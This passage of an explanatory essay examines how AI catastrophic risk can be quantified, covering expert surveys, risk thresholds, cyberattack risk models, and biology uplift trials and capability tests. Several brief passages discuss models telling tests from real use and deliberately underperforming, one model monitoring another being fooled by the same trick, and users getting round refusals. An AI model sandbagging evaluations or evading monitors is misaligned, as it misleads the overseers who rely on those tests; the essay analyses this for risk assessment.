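One question partly tests whether specialists exaggerated the severity of risks in their own fields, because all 272 experts could choose from all 24 risks. When asked which three concerned them most, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 per cent power centralisation and 21.6 per cent dangerous capabilities. All three ranked in the top five for concern, so specialist bias probably doesn't fully explain their high severity ratings. Other risks ranked very differently on the two measures. Overreliance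 on AI, for example, was eighth for concern but 20th for severity. The question cannot show whether the whole panel, all of whom work on AI risk, set every probability too high.

The 18 risks also overlap. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, is a cause of other disasters on the list. The study's press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), therefore warns readers not to combine the figures. If each risk had a probability of exactly 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10 per cent if they were all names for the same event. The experts did not estimate the combined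 chance, so the study does not show which figure is closer.

The most serious problem is that the definition is too broad. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and some experts seem to have reasoned this way. One wrote that it would be very hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. Another, rating false information, started from the roughly $10 billion a year that they thought Australians already lost to scams. The researchers originally set the threshold at $10 billion and raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Part of the 10 per cent is therefore the chance that everyday fraud and error will add up to a large sum, which most people would not call a catastrophe.

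The survey's financial limit of $100 billion is also not equivalent to a million deaths. The lower levels of the scale by Wisakanto and colleagues equate one death with $10 million in damage. At that rate, a million deaths would equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the survey's limit.

Some experts were also unsure whether to count all the harm that involves AI or only the harm that AI adds to the baseline. One gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Raters could count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond the number that the next-best test would cause.

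The study is more useful as a rough guide to priorities than as a source of probabilities. Even the order of the top five risks is uncertain, since their overall severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. But even if the panel overestimated every probability tenfold, many of these risks would still have a 1 or 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, which other industries would find hard to accept.

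### How much risk is acceptable?

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's web page for the study, describes a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" under most established frameworks. Saeri and colleagues support a similar statement in the paper with guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams, the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers.

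Regulators in other fields often divide risk into three zones. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as generally unacceptable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The regulator also holds that a single industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

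A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2.1 per cent a year, roughly 100 times that limit. The comparison is imperfect, because the British limit covers deaths at one site, while the survey covered many kinds of harm from a whole industry. Even if the experts overestimated the chance tenfold, it would still be about ten times the limit.

Wisakanto and colleagues cite aviation requirements that the probability of a catastrophic failure be below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. European guidance for aircraft makers explains where the number came from. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should be no worse. They guessed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the one-in-ten-million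 rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

Engineers can show that a design meets the standard because they know how often its parts fail. If three independent systems each fail in one hour out of 1,000, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Developers can't show this for a general-purpose model because they can't divide it into parts with known failure rates. Its safeguards also may not be independent. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, the same trick might work on both.

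AI also has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour. A chatbot that failed once in a billion conversations would still fail about once a day if it held a billion conversations a day. A limit for AI would therefore have to cover all users together over a period of time.

A limit of this kind is called a *risk threshold*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests one under which a model should not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Most developers' safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds instead.

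The argument for risk thresholds is that they limit what people care about. A capability threshold doesn't account for how many criminals want to use a model or how well their targets can defend themselves. Caputo and colleagues add that capability tests can show only the minimum a model can do, and don't show what would happen if safeguards failed. A risk threshold also credits developers for safeguards that work and lets the public compare the danger from AI with other dangers.

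The argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet measure the risk reliably. Suppose the limit for the attack on the electricity company were 1 per cent. The central estimate of 0.4 per cent would pass, but the plausible range ran from about 0.02 to 5 per cent. A developer that wanted to release its model could choose favourable assumptions and stay under the limit without making the model safer. Capability thresholds are harder to manipulate because an outsider can repeat a test.

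Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This seems the best option for now, as long as developers publish the reasoning that connects the two. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a capability threshold corresponds to a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. Caputo and colleagues would use numbers wherever the evidence is good enough, and consider cybersecurity a promising place to start because organisations already report many attacks. For harms that are hard to quantify, such as damage to fundamental rights, they would define tiers by describing scenarios, and use capabilities only if that failed too.

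Both groups consider the acceptable level of risk a public matter, though companies currently set it themselves. Leaving it to them also lets small risks add up. If ten developers each released four models a year, and each model added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, that chance would rise by about 4 points in a year without anyone exceeding a limit of 0.1 points per model. Aviation regulators avoided this problem by setting a total acceptable risk and dividing it among the possible failures. For AI, a government would have to set the total and decide each developer's share.

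## Can AI risk be calculated in numbers?

Multiplying a few rough probabilities, as in the example of the attack on the electricity company, can place a risk in a broad band. Calculating the expected harm also requires estimates of how often the triggering event happens and how much damage follows. For AI, most of these inputs are experts' guesses, which limits how reliable the result can be.

### Trees, networks and simulations

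A *fault tree* starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. The company with the coding agent would permanently lose its order database only if the agent or a human engineer deleted it and the backup also failed. If the agent deletes the database 0.2 times a year and the engineers 0.1 times, there are 0.3 deletions a year. If backups fail one time in ten, permanent loss happens 0.03 times a year.

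An *event tree* starts from one event and follows its possible consequences forwards. After a deletion, the backups work nine times in ten and the company loses an afternoon. Suppose that when they fail, the company can rebuild its orders from payment records half the time. Then 5 per cent of deletions lead to weeks of work, and another 5 per cent may put the company out of business.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. It can handle a cause that affects several steps at once. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the agent's passwords also open the backups, in which case the backups fail in six deletions out of ten instead of one. The chance that they fail after the agent deletes the database is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, twice the figure in the fault tree. The network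 can also work backwards from effects to causes. If the agent deleted the database and the backups failed, the chance that the agent had access to them would rise from 20 to 60 per cent (0.12 ÷ 0.2).

Analysts use *Monte Carlo simulation* when they don't know the exact inputs to a calculation. They give each input a range of possible values. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is.

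### A worked example

Suppose criminal groups attack businesses online, first without AI and then with it. All the figures are illustrative:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | 90% range with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 60 to 240 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 15 | 7.5 to 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1% to 9% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 to $1.8 million |
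| **Damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$32.4 million** | **$5 million to $200 million** |

The yearly damage more than tripled, even though no factor rose by more than half, because the increases multiply (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.24). An assessor who looked at one factor at a time could easily miss the combined effect.

The result is more uncertain than any of the inputs, as the ranges in the last column show. For the widest inputs, the top of the range is nine times the bottom, but for the result it is about forty times. This assumes that the factors are independent and follow lognormal distributions, in which half the central estimate is as likely as double. The simulated results average about $60 million, nearly twice the $32.4 million that comes from multiplying the central estimates, because a few very bad outcomes raise the average.

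The damage would be $900,000 if all four factors were at the bottom of their ranges and about $1.2 billion if all were at the top. Independent factors rarely all fall at the same extreme. But if one unknown drove all four, such as how skilfully criminals use AI, the 90 per cent range would run from the lower figure to the higher one.

The calculation also shows which research would narrow the range most. Knowing that the success rate was exactly 3 per cent would narrow it to between $7 million and $140 million. Knowing the exact number of groups would narrow it only to between $6 million and $180 million.

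### SaferAI's six steps

The French non-profit SaferAI has developed a full procedure for calculating AI risk in numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps and illustrates them with cyberattacks.

They begin by choosing scenarios. Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and the classifications they use allow 560 combinations. They favour attacks that have happened often, drop unrealistic ones, and look for cases where AI would make a difference.

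Next, they build a model of each scenario:

Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance that a cyberattack will succeed, some researchers divide it into stages, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. They then multiply together the chances of completing each stage, given success in the one before. If an attack has five stages and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole attack has a 33 per cent chance. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to 59 per cent. Smaller stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test of an AI model, but a detailed breakdown may leave out a route that attackers would take.

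The third step is to estimate the baseline risk, using past attacks, other statistics and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three, which is reassuring, though the check tested only one person.

Murray and colleagues then choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that change as the risk changes. They use benchmarks because these are cheap to run on every new model. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested.

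In the fifth step, experts estimate uplift, the extra help that AI gives attackers. For each factor in the risk model, they assume that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate what the factor would be if attackers had that AI model. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two limits. They then discuss each other's answers and revise their own.

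Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates into a range for yearly damage. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so it doesn't mix a pessimist's estimates with an optimist's.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. It uses two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, which the paper ranks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither benchmark measures how well a model can deceive people, although some of the attacks depend on deception.

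The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for a Delphi study, and nine took part. The nine assessed only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals lock the victim's files and demand payment. Even for this, each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability.

Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability. The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder.

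For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they told to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked its uplift estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two methods, the model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Such gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were each 60 per cent lower, the total would be about one-sixteenth as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

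The language model was also less consistent. It sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the researchers had told it that this AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline. Fraudulent email showed the largest increase. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the risk further. No single factor explained the increases in every scenario, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

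The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found that the shape of the model's ranges also lowered the estimates. Some baseline ranges included a small chance of very high values, which raised their averages. The model often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average fell even where AI made little difference. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

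The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results could help show which risks deserve priority. Even that use needs caution, because the ranking of the scenarios depends almost entirely on a language model's estimates. The researchers could compare these with a human panel's estimates in only one scenario, and the totals differed widely.

Other simplifications raise or lower the estimates. The models assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not improve their protection, which makes the risk look higher. But they also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and give little weight to rare, enormous losses, which makes it look lower. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

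### What a benchmark score means for an attack

An earlier pilot helps explain why the experts disagreed. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, studied only the stage of an attack on a large company in which the attackers create and install malicious software. They told experts that a criminal group without AI would succeed 25 per cent of the time, then showed them five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours.

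The experts thought that the AI models of the time would raise the chance of success to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. Only seven people answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood them.

Most of the disagreement was between the experts' two discussion groups. On the fourth task, the three remaining experts in one group answered 55 or 60 per cent, while both in the other answered 33 per cent. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The second thought a tidy puzzle does not represent real attacks, which involve many messy, connected problems.

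Murray and colleagues call this uncertainty about what a test result means in practice the "inference gap". More puzzles would not close it, because both groups already accepted that the AI could solve them. A trial comparing attackers with and without AI would help more. Members of each group may also have influenced one another, since people revised their answers after hearing the discussion. There were too few experts to tell how much of the split was due to chance.

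### From a laboratory trial to an epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, starts from a trial result instead of a benchmark score. It covers attacks in which one person or a very small group makes a virus that causes an epidemic.

The model has six inputs: how many people have relevant training, what share could make a virus, what share would fail or be stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti estimated these from past attacks, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

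Righetti then asked what would happen if a trial showed that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if experts judged that AI could also help to plan an attack. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The table shows the central figures, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets, assuming that nobody adds safeguards:

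| Estimate | Yearly chance of such an epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| Righetti, with AI help | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Reviewers, with AI help | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The roughly sevenfold increase is more reliable than either the 0.15 or the 1.0 per cent figure alone. Much of the uncertainty concerns how often an attack would become an epidemic and how many people would die. Righetti used the same estimates for these with and without AI, so an error in either would raise or lower both results together. For the same reason, the overlap between the two ranges does not mean that AI might make no difference.

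The reviewers' agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation. They were reviewing Righetti's work, so its figures may have influenced theirs.

The calculation connects a test result to a limit on harm. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, which matches the level OpenAI defines as severe harm. A developer could use such a calculation to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

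Analysts can also work backwards from the loss. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in July 2026, starts from a $100 billion loss. To cause that much damage, an attack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. This shows how far attackers would have to exceed anything they have achieved, but it does not give a probability. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by John Halstead and Righetti, models malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It notes that few published models explain how an AI's cyber abilities might lead to harm.

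### Are the numbers worth having?

One obvious objection is that the numbers look more precise than they are. "1.0 per cent a year" sounds like a measurement, and people may repeat it without the range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. SaferAI replies that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, and its pilot supports this. If both groups had written only that AI gave attackers "meaningful help", they might never have discovered that they disagreed about whether puzzles resemble real attacks. But numbers reveal disagreements only about the questions in the model, so experts can agree on every number and still misjudge the risk if the model leaves out an important route to harm.

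Another problem is that the factors influence each other. A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's post on the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that profitable attacks attract more attackers, while heavy losses lead victims to improve their defences. In the worked example, if defenders responded by bringing the success rate back down to 2 per cent, the yearly damage would be $21.6 million instead of $32.4 million. The reader suggested that it might be more informative to ask experts directly for the total damage. An expert could then allow for reactions that the multi-step model leaves out, but nobody else could check the expert's reasoning as they can the model's. Asking for both would be useful, because a large gap between the two answers would show that something was missing from one of them.

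Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their methodology does not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. They also identify a more serious error. If tests understate what an AI can do, because the testers did not try hard enough or the AI deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Adding more scenarios would not help, since they would all contain the same error.

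Benchmarks become outdated quickly. According to the nine-scenario study by Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench tasks in May 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent in 2025. Once models can solve every task, the benchmark cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. Assessors then need a harder benchmark and another round of expert estimates, which can take up to a month of part-time work per scenario.

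The hardest objection to answer is that there are few outcomes to check the estimates against. Attackers do not publish their failures, and companies often hide successful attacks. Even the baseline, the yearly cost of cybercrime, is disputed. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (2026) surveyed 27 estimates and concluded that the uncertainty makes it hard for developers to tell when AI would push the damage past the limits they set. If attacks increase, analysts may struggle to separate the effect of one AI model from that of newer models, better defences or changes in the criminal market.

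Some predictions can be tested, however. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the rise would be large enough for security companies to notice. They also want to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers. A track record of such predictions would show whether the method works, which can't be established by agreement among experts.

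Until then, the numbers are more useful for deciding what to study than for deciding whether to release a model. They are precise enough for a release decision only if the whole plausible range falls on one side of the limit. In the worked example, it would with a limit of $2 billion a year but not with one of $50 million.

### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

All these methods need a scenario to start from. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that imagining disasters is the main difficulty with frontier AI. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible disasters, and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Officials would combine the results, and the cycle would repeat. The two teams should work independently so that the people who write a vivid story don't also judge how likely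 it is.

The US government already runs part of such a system for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying it for AI. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud-computing provider at about the same time. All but the smallest insurers in the relevant markets must take part, and at least 90 per cent respond. The terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

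Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster could be much larger than a terrorist attack and could trigger other disasters, but they argue that much of the damage would still be familiar. Insurers can estimate the cost of a long cloud computing outage whether or not AI caused it. Carpenter and colleagues add that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in late 2001, and that the market for terrorism insurance is now thriving.

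*Dark Speculation* also predicts that underwriting would restrain exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. The Treasury's exercise does not show that it would, because insurers are asked how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants, for example, produced losses of more than $240 billion. Kaplan and Garrick define risk by scenario, probability and damage, and an AI version of the exercise would need to cover all three, as *Dark Speculation* proposes.

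Insurers have much less experience estimating the probability of an AI disaster than the cost of a ruined building. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause losses to build up across different types of insurance, which makes the total harder to estimate from separate policies.

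The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models, while specialist AI insurers think the largest developers may face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, from October 2026. Insurers often price AI policies by running simulated tests to see how often a model makes mistakes. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, they would also have to judge how test results relate to real harm, which SaferAI's experts disagreed about.

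## What do tests of a model's capabilities show about risk?

The implications of a test result for real harm depend on the kind of test and on whether the model passed. Much of the best evidence comes from biology, where researchers have tested AI models on written problems and also watched people use the models in a laboratory.

### Four kinds of test

In an *automated benchmark*, a computer marks the model's answers. In *expert red-teaming*, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model or break its safeguards. In a *simulation of a whole task*, a model attempts a long chain of steps, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. In a *controlled uplift trial*, researchers randomly assign people to use either an AI model or only ordinary tools such as the internet, then compare the two groups.

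| Kind of test | Cost | Realism | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Low; takes days at most | Low, because the tasks are short and tidy | The model has relevant knowledge and may need closer testing | The model is probably weaker than others that score higher |
| Expert red-teaming | Days or weeks of specialists' time | Moderate; depends on the specialists | A particular kind of dangerous help is possible | These specialists found no way in the time they had |
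| Simulation of a whole task | High | High, apart from the harmless substitutes | The model can link the steps together | The model could not do so with these tools |
| Controlled uplift trial | Very high; can take months | High for the people and tasks in the trial | The model helps people like these, and by roughly how much | If the trial is large enough, a limit on how much it helps them |

An uplift trial can need well over a hundred people. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for the British government in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

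The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three arguments that developers build from capability tests. The one that takes the least work compares a new model with one the developer has already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower, the developer may stop testing. This argument works only if the earlier judgement was right and the benchmarks cover the danger.

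A *bottleneck* argument starts from a step that attackers find hard, such as laboratory work. If tests over a few days or weeks show that the model does not make this step easier, attackers should still be unable to carry out the attack. But experts may have chosen the wrong step, and an attacker might use a second model for whatever the first does badly.

In a *threat simulation*, testers run a large part of an attack from start to finish, sometimes as an uplift trial, so they don't have to guess which step matters most. The Forum considers this the most direct widely available measure of risk, but too expensive to repeat for every model.

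A model can do well on separate tasks and still fail when it has to combine them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, found that the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time. In a simulated computer network with nine targets, models increasingly reached the easiest of the first three but seldom reached the other two.

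### Why a failed test proves little

If a model completes a task in a fair test, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the failure may be due to bad luck, poor instructions or the wrong tools. Most results therefore set a lower bound on what a model can do.

A model can fail a test through bad luck even if it can sometimes do the task. AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at each task. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail all ten about 60 per cent of the time, but an attacker could keep trying.

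A model's refusals can also hide an ability that attackers could still reach by getting around its safety training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers therefore keep a version that refuses fewer requests for use in testing.

*Elicitation* is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and other software around one leading model. This raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model itself. AISI's best set-up needed about 13 per cent as much text processing as a basic one to reach a 25 per cent success rate. An attacker who made similar improvements would get better results for less money.

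Testers can always try harder, so they need a rule for when to stop. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort likely attackers could make. An amateur might copy a trick from the internet, while a well-funded group could retrain a model whose files it had obtained. Outsiders also keep finding better techniques after a model's release. Developers can allow for this by leaving a margin below the danger level or treating a result as valid for only a limited time.

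Models can sometimes tell a test from real use. This weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones, because a model could hide an ability by answering badly but could not solve problems beyond its ability. By December 2025, AISI had shown that models could underperform subtly when told to, but had not found one doing so unprompted.

A test score is a lower bound only on the model's ability at the tested task. A model that answers 60 per cent of virology questions correctly might do better with more elicitation, but the score does not set a minimum on how much the model would help a person using it. Researchers need studies with human participants to measure that.

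### OpenAI's early-warning study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported one of the first large trials of this kind on LLMs (large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots). The company wanted a "tripwire" that would show when a model gave people better access to dangerous biological information than the internet did.

The study recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks covering the stages of an attack. Specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

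GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction was reasonable, since five measures on five tasks in two groups make 50 comparisons, and two or three of those would probably pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. But OpenAI noted that if it had looked only at total accuracy, the difference would have been significant.

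The correction reduces false alarms but makes a study more likely to miss a real effect. As OpenAI recognised, that makes it a poor choice for a test meant to give early warning, because missing a dangerous model could be far worse than retesting a safe one. The study was also small, with about 25 people in each half-group, so it could detect only very large effects.

It is also hard to tell whether experts really gained more than students, because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent time trying to get round its refusals. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools. OpenAI had no agreed figure for how large an increase would be dangerous, so even a clear result would have been hard to act on.

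The study is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is far behind the best models. It also tested only what people could write. OpenAI found that instructions for dangerous biological work were already easier to find online than it had expected. Since biological attacks have remained rare, it suggested that a lack of practical skill and laboratory access was more likely to be stopping attackers than a lack of information.

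### Trials in the laboratory

By early 2025, written test results had become much more worrying. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about experiments that had gone wrong, even in the experts' own specialties. Nobody knew whether such answers would help a beginner do laboratory work.

The first trials were very small. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to carry out a common, harmless procedure. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable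 to AI about one time in four.

The paper gives totals of four and three successes after a second attempt, but the separate attempts it describes add up to only two for the internet group. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. An eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic in the same year found no evidence of uplift, according to a comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

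*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial, which was much larger, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus. They had an equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

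The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) did, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

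The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore does not prove that AI gave beginners no help.

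Several other results point towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

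Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the researchers added the analysis after completion rates turned out to be low. Still, the upper end of the interval makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied beginners' success on a typical task by more than about 2.6, which no written test could have shown.

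### Why written tests show larger effects

The contrast with written tests is striking. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which there was an expert score. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that the beginners' accuracy was still low, at about 17 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without. (The figure of 4.16 comes from a statistical model, so it differs from the simple ratio of these averages.)

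AISI found that AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a workable laboratory plan by 4.7 (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds can mislead readers who take them for probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 10 per cent chance to 34 per cent, but a 50 per cent chance only to 82 per cent. This is one reason not to treat the 4.7, the 4.16 and the 1.42 as measures of the same thing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written and laboratory studies.

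Part of the gap arises because beginners fail to draw out much of what a model can do when they have to ask the questions and choose among the answers. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, from May 2026, compares scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about solving problems in experiments. Experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, and beginners with AI scored 28 per cent. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own.

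Beginners also find it hard to spot mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner could lose days to an error that an expert might notice at once. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

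Errors also matter more in laboratory work than in an exam, because every step has to work. A score of 90 per cent is good on a written test, but a 20-step experiment in which each step works 90 per cent of the time succeeds only 12 per cent of the time.

It matters which of these explanations is most important, because better models would fix only some of the problems. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. The beginners' lack of hands-on skill, often called *tacit knowledge*, was therefore not the only barrier. A 2026 model gave correct recommendations where a mid-2025 model had been wrong. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result may already be out of date.

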